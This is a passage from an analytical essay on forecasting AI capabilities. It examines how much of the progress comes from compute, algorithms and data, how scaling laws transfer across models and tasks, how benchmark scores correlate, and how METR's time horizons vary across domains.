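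The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to recognise images halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, but every 0.7 months for an accuracy of 88%. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate also depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. By their extrapolation, the efficiency of one series of modern models grows by 63% a year relative to a type of network common before 2017, and not at all relative to a simpler version of the modern design.

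Finally, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the remainder may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It also suggests that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and changes to the models mattered much less. The distinction matters for forecasting because improvements in data and in algorithms may run out at different times.

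### The case that compute is the main cause

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the direct estimate most favourable to scaling. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression includes compute, release period and developer, so a developer's lasting advantages don't count as effects of compute. They attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

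That last figure probably exaggerates the role of compute. The best model in the first period of their data is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased only about 50-fold over the period they studied, and would have contributed about twice as much as shared algorithmic progress. The developer adjustment also can't remove advantages that grew over time, such as better post-training at the companies that were increasing their compute fastest.

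A stronger argument is that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and good ideas may get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues formalise this by assuming that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. In their model, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute:

growth of algorithms = r × growth of experimental compute

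The constant r is larger if research responds strongly to extra compute, and smaller if ideas quickly get harder to find. The time horizon then grows as follows:

growth of horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

Here "growth" means growth in the logarithm of a quantity, and 0.45 comes from the comparison within model families. If training and experimental compute grow together, both terms in the brackets are proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon.

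Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They projected that AI systems would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

About half of this predicted effect depends on the assumption about research. In the calculation behind the table, training compute directly accounts for about 53% of the horizon trend, so halving its growth would remove 27% of the trend. The other 23 percentage points come from slower algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version where researchers' labour contributes to algorithmic progress and continues to grow. Halving compute growth then slowed the horizon's growth by about 45%, still much more than the direct effect of 27%.

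Compute may also determine how much an algorithm is worth. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the most important improvements bring larger gains at larger scales. Since the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, part of what looks like algorithmic progress over time may be the growing benefit of older ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case:

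capability = min(A, T) × T

In a world where compute limits capability, algorithm quality of 100 and training compute of 10 might give a capability of 100. Doubling algorithm quality would change nothing, but doubling compute would raise capability to 400. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms would eventually bring no further gains. The paper treats this as a limiting case and examines why the real world differs. It also considers the evidence against a simple constant multiplier conclusive, which is too strong because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small models.

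### What compute growth leaves unexplained

The proportional relationship in Whitfill and colleagues' model is partly a result of its inputs. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so their logarithms rose in proportion. The same is true of anything else that grew exponentially in those years, such as the number of researchers. Comparisons within model families support a direct effect of compute, but they can't show that experimental compute caused the algorithmic progress, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues describe their evidence as limited.

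Smaller models have also improved greatly. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. At the frontier, Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. This progress can't come from the compute in the models' own training runs, which fell. Part of it may depend on compute used elsewhere, for instance in experiments or in a larger model used for distillation.

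Changes in pace are another problem for the view that compute explains nearly all of the trend. Recent results on METR's tasks roughly halve the doubling time of the horizon. If the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, the logarithmic growth rate of compute would have to double to produce this change, for example from fourfold to sixteenfold a year. METR attributed most of the similar acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, not to faster compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes that cause because it assumes that labour doesn't limit progress.

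Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. In their data, every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The evidence for a sudden change is weak, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. It is also debatable whether reasoning models are evidence against scaling as the cause. Developers had to find new training methods to build them, but the models also use more compute for each answer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning began to work partly because earlier training, improved mostly by scaling up models and data, had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks and learn from those successes. If so, scaling and new methods were both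 necessary, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

The evidence suggests that compute directly accounts for a substantial part of the trend, perhaps around half, but its total effect remains uncertain. A natural experiment could reduce that uncertainty. Whitfill suggests looking for events that change how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage that also forced researchers to run fewer experiments would not meet that condition, but it would show the total effect, which most forecasters need.

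The slowdown in OpenAI's projections would be such a test if it happens and other developers slow down too. Forecasters can state their predictions in advance, as Campbell and Stanley recommended. If compute growth halves and only the direct effect matters, the central estimates in the table imply that the trend will keep 69% to 84% of its pace. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the trend will keep 50%. The difference should be measurable within a few years, unless growing use of AI in research speeds up progress at the same time and hides the slowdown.

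## Does the effect of scaling hold for other models, scales and tasks?

Even if extra compute caused much of the past improvement on a benchmark, it may not have the same effect elsewhere. Researchers estimated that effect for particular models, sizes and tasks, under one training method. When forecasters apply the estimate to future frontier models, several of these conditions often change at once.

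### From small models to large ones

Tests of a method on small models are a good guide to large ones if the method saves the same share of compute at every size. Gundlach and colleagues examined this assumption with language models of up to 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), which are thousands of times smaller than the largest current models.

They began with ablations, swapping one modern component for an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text). Normalisation keeps the network's internal numbers stable, and moving it earlier in each layer raised efficiency by 87%. A newer way of representing word order raised it by 44%, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate raised it by less than 5%.

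Multiplying these individual gains by the gain from switching to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, gives 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes at once was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of separate improvements will therefore tend to overestimate the gain from combining them.

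Next, they trained three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM (the leading type of language network before 2017), a Transformer with older components, and a modern Transformer. For each design, the best loss L at a given amount of compute C followed this curve:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which sets how fast the rest of the loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components developers added after 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size.

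The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers depends on scale. To match an older Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, which is about 2.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute and about 90-fold over six such increases.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with about a millionth of that compute might see a total gain of only 20-fold. Large and small developers who adopted the same methods therefore saw very different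 amounts of algorithmic progress.

The curve also explains why the measured efficiency of modern models keeps rising relative to LSTMs but barely rises relative to older Transformers. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage over LSTMs would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or roughly 60% a year, even without new inventions. A forecaster who adds that 60% to a separate term for growing compute counts some of the effect of compute twice.

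The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more certain, because it held in every variation.

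This result also means that small-scale tests can miss valuable methods. A method with a better scaling exponent may look unremarkable in a small model, or even make it worse, and show its advantage only with far more compute.

### From one model family to another

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of existing models instead of new training runs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that their method condenses each model's benchmark scores into a few capability numbers, which replace model size in predicting the model's results on other tasks.

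Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the relation between compute and a benchmark score in a general form:

score = γ + (1 − γ)·σ(a + b·log C)

Here γ is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 with four answer options, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The constant a sets the starting level, and b is the effect of compute. Owen's earlier method uses the same a and b for all model families, so forecasters can apply it to any new model, but it doesn't account for differences between families. Ruan and colleagues give each family its own a and b, which is more realistic, but these values are hard to estimate because researchers often have scores for only three to five models in a family.

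Maia Polo and colleagues chose a compromise in which families have different starting levels but the same response to scale. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, developed it further, using 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. For each skill, such as mathematics or following instructions, they assume:

θ = u + β₁·log s + β₂·log t + β₃·log s·log t

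θ is the model's skill, s is its number of parameters and t is the amount of training text. The family's starting level u absorbs everything else its members share, such as data quality and training methods. A benchmark score then depends on the skills the benchmark requires:

expected score = γ + (1 − γ)·σ(λ·θ + d)

The weights λ are how much the benchmark draws on each skill, and d is how easy the benchmark is. Four skills were enough to describe the 12 benchmarks well.

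Cai and colleagues also compared several simpler scaling laws on models they had left out of the fitting, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The table gives the average error in percentage points for two of these laws. One uses a single curve for all model families, and the other gives each family its own starting level.

| Benchmark | One curve for all families | Own starting level for each family |
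|---|---|---|
| All 12 benchmarks | 14.2 | 4.8 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 25.6 | 4.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.7 | 4.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| MATH (hard mathematics problems) | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Ignoring model families roughly tripled the average error, but made no real difference on MATH. The four-skill model had an average error of 7.1 points. It was less accurate than the simple law that gave each family its own starting level, but easier to interpret.

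These results suggest that compute has a similar effect across families even when their levels differ. But the better-performing law is built on the assumption of a shared response, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence for that assumption. Cai and colleagues leave a version with different responses to future work. They expect that base models and post-trained models may gain differently from extra parameters or data.

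Families that respond identically to compute can still show different gains in score. Suppose ten times more compute adds 1 to the input of σ in every family, and guessing plays no role. A family that starts at −4 goes from 2% to 5%, one that starts at −1 goes from 27% to 50%, and one that starts at 1 goes from 73% to 88%. Someone comparing the gains in percentage points would wrongly conclude that compute helps the second family most.

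Kearns criticises observational scaling laws because model size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that their main capability number is largely a stand-in for size. The finding that this "capability" rises with scale is therefore partly circular. In his own model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities determine scores apart from measurement error. This model predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

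Forecasting frontier models is also difficult because the next model often starts a new family. Maia Polo and colleagues can estimate a family's starting level, u, from one tested member, but a new family has no tested members before its first release. If better methods keep raising u, a forecast based on an old family will be too low. A forecast could extrapolate the past rise in u, but this would bring back the confounding by calendar time that affects other estimates of compute's effect.

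The effect of ten times more compute also depends on how a developer divides it between parameters and training data. For mathematics, Cai and colleagues estimated a larger coefficient for data (0.77) than for parameters (0.43), while for common sense they estimated 0.38 for data and 0.84 for parameters. With about 6.4 × 10²² operations, their best model for mathematics would have 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, and their best model for common sense would have 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens. Both allocations are extreme because they lie at the edge of the permitted range of data.

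### From loss to scores and useful work

The original scaling laws predict loss rather than benchmark scores or useful work. A forecast of useful work therefore depends on how compute relates to loss, how loss relates to benchmark scores, and how those scores relate to useful work.

The relation between compute and loss is the most regular, but its constants vary with the training setup. The modern Transformer's exponent of 0.093 implies that ten times more compute removes 19% of the reducible loss. An influential 2022 study found an exponent of 0.154, which implies a 30% reduction. That study used different training text and a different tokenizer.

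Even this relation has misled developers. Scaling laws published in 2020 implied that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models, but the 2022 study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error partly to fitting the laws on small models.

The relation between loss and benchmark scores is less reliable. Kearns points out that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text like its training data, which is different from how well it reasons or solves problems. Scores can also change while loss stays the same. He cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem greatly changed a model's results.

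Scores are nevertheless often predictable from size and data. Cai and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals for held-out models, and nearly all the intervals contained the observed score. The intervals were also narrow for most of the 12 benchmarks. The exceptions were GPQA and MuSR, where scores did not rise cleanly with model size. However, the benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks, because the creators of the leaderboard that supplied the data chose its newer benchmarks partly for how well they distinguish between models.

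A hypothetical example shows how a steady fall in loss can produce uneven gains later in the chain. The loss in the table falls with the measured exponent of 0.093, but the other two relations are invented. The job is five tasks in a row, all of which must succeed.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Benchmark score | Success on a five-task job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.42 | 16% | 0.01% |
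| 100 | 1.95 | 55% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 84% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 1.27 | 95% | 77% |

The benchmark score rises fastest between 10 and 100 units of compute, when attempts at the job still almost always fail. Success on the job rises fastest in the next step and keeps rising strongly as the benchmark approaches saturation. A forecaster who expected the same percentage-point gains on the job would be too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later. Real jobs may also have standards that no benchmark task includes.

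### When developers change how they train and use models

Most of the estimates above come from pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and inference scaling, and effects measured for pre-training may not hold for either.

The problem already appears with older post-training methods. Cai and colleagues found that skill at following instructions depended only weakly on model size and data, probably because developers mostly add it after pre-training. The chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models were clearly better at following instructions than the base versions, but differed little in the other skills. Extra pre-training compute, by contrast, tends to raise all of these skills.

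Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but at a much higher cost per answer. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A single gain of this size would move the trend forward by 17 months without changing its later growth rate. An analyst with data from only the months around the shift could easily mistake it for lasting acceleration.

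The growth rate could also rise for a while as developers expand reinforcement learning from a small base. A developer that spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training can expand it a hundredfold while only doubling its total compute. The next tenfold expansion would multiply the total by 5.5. Even if every tenfold expansion brings the same gain, progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up much of the compute budget, unless the budget grows faster. Forecasts based on the effect measured during the early expansion would then be too high.

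With inference scaling, the effect depends strongly on the mix of tasks. The simplest form is repeated sampling, in which a model makes k independent attempts at a problem and succeeds if any of them is correct. If each attempt at problem i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the overall chance of success is:

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

The chance of failing every time falls exponentially with k. Across a whole benchmark, however, earlier researchers had found a much slower improvement:

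−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to problems with a tiny chance of success on each attempt, which account for most of the failures that remain after many attempts. The paper proves that the slower curve appears when the share of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. It also confirms the pattern with the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems. The exponent b therefore depends on both the model and how difficulty varies within the set of problems.

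Two invented benchmarks show how much this matters. On the uniform benchmark, every problem has a 5% chance of success per attempt. On the mixed benchmark, half the problems have a 9.9% chance and half have a 0.1% chance.

| Attempts per problem | Uniform benchmark | Mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

The model scores the same on both benchmarks with one attempt, but with 100 attempts it solves almost all of the uniform benchmark and fails nearly half of the other. A forecaster would therefore be far too optimistic if they assumed that extra attempts help as much on a mixed set of office tasks as on the uniform benchmark.

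This kind of transfer can work if someone measures how difficulty varies in the target setting. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of single-attempt success rates and use it to calculate the effect of more attempts. On simulated data, this gave about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fitting. The calculation requires independent attempts, and extra attempts only help in practice if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Mathematicians can use a proof checker for this, but managers have no equivalent tool for choosing among business plans. The result also doesn't directly predict the returns from letting a model reason for longer in a single attempt, because that differs from repeated sampling.

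Defenders of trend extrapolation can reply that the overall trend has already continued through several changes of method. GPT-2 learned only to predict text, while o3 also went through large-scale reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering, yet Kwa and colleagues fitted a single exponential to the time horizons of models from GPT-2 to o3. When one method yields smaller gains, developers have an incentive to look for another, so overall capability may rise more steadily than the contribution of any one method.

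This is a good reason not to predict that progress will stop whenever a method runs out. It is weaker evidence that the growth rate will stay the same, since METR's recent results no longer fit the original doubling time. There have also been few major changes of method. If there have been four, and each had only an 80% chance of keeping the trend on course, all four would still have succeeded 41% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates add to this concern, because the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic efficiency gain in their calculation.

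A steady overall trend also doesn't show that the effect of compute stayed constant. The returns to pre-training could have fallen while new methods made up the difference. To measure how much compute adds under the newer methods, researchers would need to compare models that share the same pre-training and differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning, using the same budget for each answer.

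## Does a trend on one benchmark hold on others?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs, using the models that have scores on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

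Correlations between benchmark scores show how much the benchmarks have in common, but they can't establish that progress on one will appear on the others at the same pace.

### The general factor

Factor analysis, a method from human intelligence testing, looks for a few unobserved quantities that could produce the correlations between many tests. In the simplest version, a single ability g affects every benchmark:

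score on benchmark j = λⱼ·g + uⱼ

A general factor, g, is a single dimension that accounts for most of the variation the benchmarks share. The loading λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on g, and uⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. With standardised scores, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. If a group of benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings imply, a second factor can account for the excess.

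Language models have a strong general factor, meaning that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, but Kearns argues that this factor largely reflects model size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in Kearns's data, from a public leaderboard, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Psychologists can use factor analysis without this adjustment because human populations have no scaling laws.

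Zhu repeated the exercise on recent models, using release date instead of size because their developers mostly keep parameter counts secret. The data come from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which tests every model with the same harness. They cover 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, but the main tests use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

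The first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences in models' factor scores (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the part of every score that release date predicted, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The date component reflects real improvement in newer models, but it also means that much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones.

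Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments, command-line tasks and customer service. Zhu tested whether these four form a separate factor, keeping a factor only if it was stronger than one extracted from random numbers. The second factor had a strength of 0.91, below the required 1.57, so the test did not separate the work benchmarks from the academic ones. With only 96 configurations, the test could easily miss a weak factor.

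A prediction test gave a different answer. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11.

| Information used | Variation explained in the omitted economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The three factors predicted slightly better than the average score, and the improvement was larger than chance would easily explain. But the average score predicted better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted these data worse. The three factors also did better on the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. For someone choosing between current models, an overall score is therefore a good but incomplete guide to these four benchmarks. The test is weaker evidence about whether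 performance on academic benchmarks predicts performance on economic ones, since the 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks.

### Why correlation doesn't show equal growth

The correlation between two benchmarks doesn't measure how fast models improve on each. Suppose the best models of four successive years have time horizons of 1, 8, 64 and 512 minutes on one benchmark, and of 1, 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5 minutes on another. The models rank in the same order on both, and the logarithms of the horizons have a correlation of almost exactly 1. Yet the horizon doubles every four months on the first benchmark and about every 20 months on the second.

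Factor analysis is usually run on rescaled scores, which no longer show growth rates. Zhu rescaled each of the 12 benchmarks to have the same average and spread because they use different units. A benchmark on which models improved enormously then looks the same as one on which they barely improved, as long as the models keep their relative positions.

The best scores on two benchmarks can also rise at the same rate even if models that do better on one don't tend to do better on the other. For example, one company might always lead in coding and another in vision, while the best score in each field rises by 10 points a year. Among models from any single year, those better at coding would then be worse at vision.

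Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with few scores spread over many years will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A strong correlation in such data shows that scores on both benchmarks rose over those years, but a forecaster has to compare the slopes to find out whether they rose equally fast.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Forecasters often choose a benchmark by its label and expect a trend on one "reasoning" test to hold on others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels justify this expectation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. They then dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer formatting.

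Convergence means that benchmarks of the same concept rank models similarly, and discrimination means that benchmarks of different concepts agree less. Capability benchmarks showed convergence but little discrimination, since a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as well as two benchmarks of the same concept. Summarisation was the exception. Desai and colleagues also found that, on individual questions, a single shared ability predicted the answers on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks about as well as two separate abilities did.

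A general factor would produce this pattern, and Desai and colleagues did not remove it before comparing concepts. Their result therefore doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same, but it does mean that a shared label is a poor reason to expect scores on one benchmark to follow scores on another especially closely.

Correlations between safety benchmarks for bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability scores, so someone who knew only that the correlation was strong could predict the wrong direction for a trend.

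Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks in which another language model marked free-text answers formed a fairly distinct group. This is a reason for caution when projecting from multiple-choice tests to open-ended writing, even on the same subject.

Sometimes a benchmark's trend reflects a different ability from the one it is named for. BBQ-accuracy, a common measure of social bias, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, such as whether the man or the woman at a gym is strong. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, so rising scores could come from better reasoning with no change in bias. Desai and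 colleagues found similar results for models released before and after October 2024.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The "Rosetta Stone" method of Ho and colleagues goes further than correlation by using an equation in which a score depends on α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would give the same predictions, so they used WinoGrande, a common-sense test, as the reference point and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

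Scores can rise at different rates on different benchmarks even when a single number represents capability. In log-odds, a benchmark's score rises by its slope, α, times the growth in capability. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, one year's progress would raise a score of 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 90% on one with a slope of 4.

The method assumes that the ratio between these growth rates never changes, so a benchmark that has risen four times as fast as another in log-odds is expected to keep doing so. The equation cannot represent a field that falls behind for two years and then catches up. Such deviations become errors in the fit or shift the estimated capability of the models involved.

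A good average fit can hide such deviations. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite their colleague Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data. He called this combination of strong coding with weak vision and maths "Claudiness".

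A score that combines several benchmarks predicts better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons from each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The median benchmark explained 62% of the variation in log horizon, compared with 85% for the combined score. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench were worse than guessing the average horizon. These comparisons use few models, but they give reason not to project directly from one benchmark to another, even when both test software skills.

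The combined trend also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably favours maths and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even with the same questions. The mix of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index also changes over time. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI had begun tracking 22 more benchmarks within about a month, in areas including cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, and that seven of the latest now fed into the index. If progress in these areas is faster or slower than in maths, recent growth in the index isn't quite comparable with earlier growth.

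Scoring each model on several dimensions would reveal more than a single score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores models on four dimensions and compares three of them with human performance.

| Dimension | Frontier models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Ahead of every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Level with skilled generalists around summer 2026 |
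| Fluid intelligence | Probably ahead of average people, behind experts until 2027 or 2028 if the trend stays linear |

The dates are not robust, because four of the model's ten runs converged on another solution that shifts the dates by months or years. The fourth dimension covers older question-and-answer tests.

Different abilities also depend on different choices by developers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 63 tasks on 18 kinds of demand and estimated 15 models' abilities on the same scales. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while reasoning, abstraction and social understanding improved in models that work through a problem step by step before answering.

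If developers stopped enlarging their models but let them reason for longer, scores could keep rising on reasoning benchmarks while flattening on knowledge benchmarks. A general factor estimated from past models would not predict this, because size and reasoning increased together in those models. A forecaster who knows which abilities the target tasks demand and what developers plan to scale has a better chance of predicting it.

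### Growth rates in different domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared growth rates in time horizon across nine existing benchmarks. Each benchmark had public scores and some way to estimate how long its tasks take a person. METR fitted the same kind of success curve it had used for its own software tasks, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

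| Domain | Result |
|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, science questions and maths contests | Horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages (OSWorld, WebArena) | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
| Self-driving (Tesla FSD) | Horizon doubling about every 20 months |
| Video understanding (Video-MME, CG-Bench) | No meaningful horizon, because length barely predicts difficulty |

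Performance levels don't carry over between these domains. As a simpler example, METR notes that computers became superhuman at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016. Growth rates were more similar, at least between software and computer use. METR put computer use about two years behind the software and reasoning group, the delay expected from a 50-fold gap if both grew at the same rate.

Some of that gap may come from inadequate tools. In a sample of failed OSWorld attempts, about three quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Fixing the clicks would probably raise the time horizon once without changing its later growth rate. Inaccurate clicking may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's code.

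The finding about computer use is less certain than the one about software. When METR had only a model's overall score, it could not estimate how steeply success falls with task length, so it assumed the same steepness as on its own tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Under this assumption, a rise in score from 50% to 90% on a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 10-minute and 40-minute tasks would mean that the horizon grew from 20 minutes to about 5 hours, or 3.9 doublings. If each doubling of length instead multiplied the odds of failure by 3.3, the horizon would have grown to only 96 minutes, or 2.3 doublings.

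When METR checked the method on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with results for easy, medium and hard problems, using only overall scores made growth look too fast. METR lacks results for individual OSWorld and WebArena tasks, so nobody knows whether the growth rates for those benchmarks have a similar error. On METR's own software tasks, using only overall scores worked well, with horizons usually within 25% of the original estimates.

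Many of the human times are also rough. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa of METR used his own approximate speed on practice problems, and for the MATH benchmark he timed himself on 28 questions. If he is uniformly faster or slower than other people, this changes only the level of the trend, not its growth rate. However, METR warns that the trend is fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths.

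METR needed a separate method for self-driving, so it took the average distance that Tesla drivers report between takeovers and converted it into minutes. If takeovers happen at random once every 100 minutes on average, half of all 69-minute drives will need no takeover, so the horizon is 69 minutes. Drivers may use the system only on roads they trust it with, which would distort the figures. The series also follows one company's driving software rather than general-purpose models, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. The slow growth could therefore be specific to Tesla, to driving or to both.

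The time horizon for computer use was roughly two minutes in early 2025 and would have to double 10.2 times to reach a 40-hour week. That would take 3.4 years at one doubling every four months, 5.1 years at one every six months and 17 years at one every 20 months. METR suggested that even domains with horizons of seconds to minutes might reach days or weeks within five years, but only if their horizons grow about as fast as those for software.

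Later results are consistent with fast growth in computer use. Globaia, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best models scored between 1% and 20% as recently as 2024 on four agent benchmarks covering web navigation, terminal commands, computer use and cybersecurity, and now score between 66% and 93%. These percentages don't give a doubling time, but they are evidence against computer use stagnating at a low level.

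### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that small decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, even though the model got almost a fifth of the questions about the shortest videos wrong.

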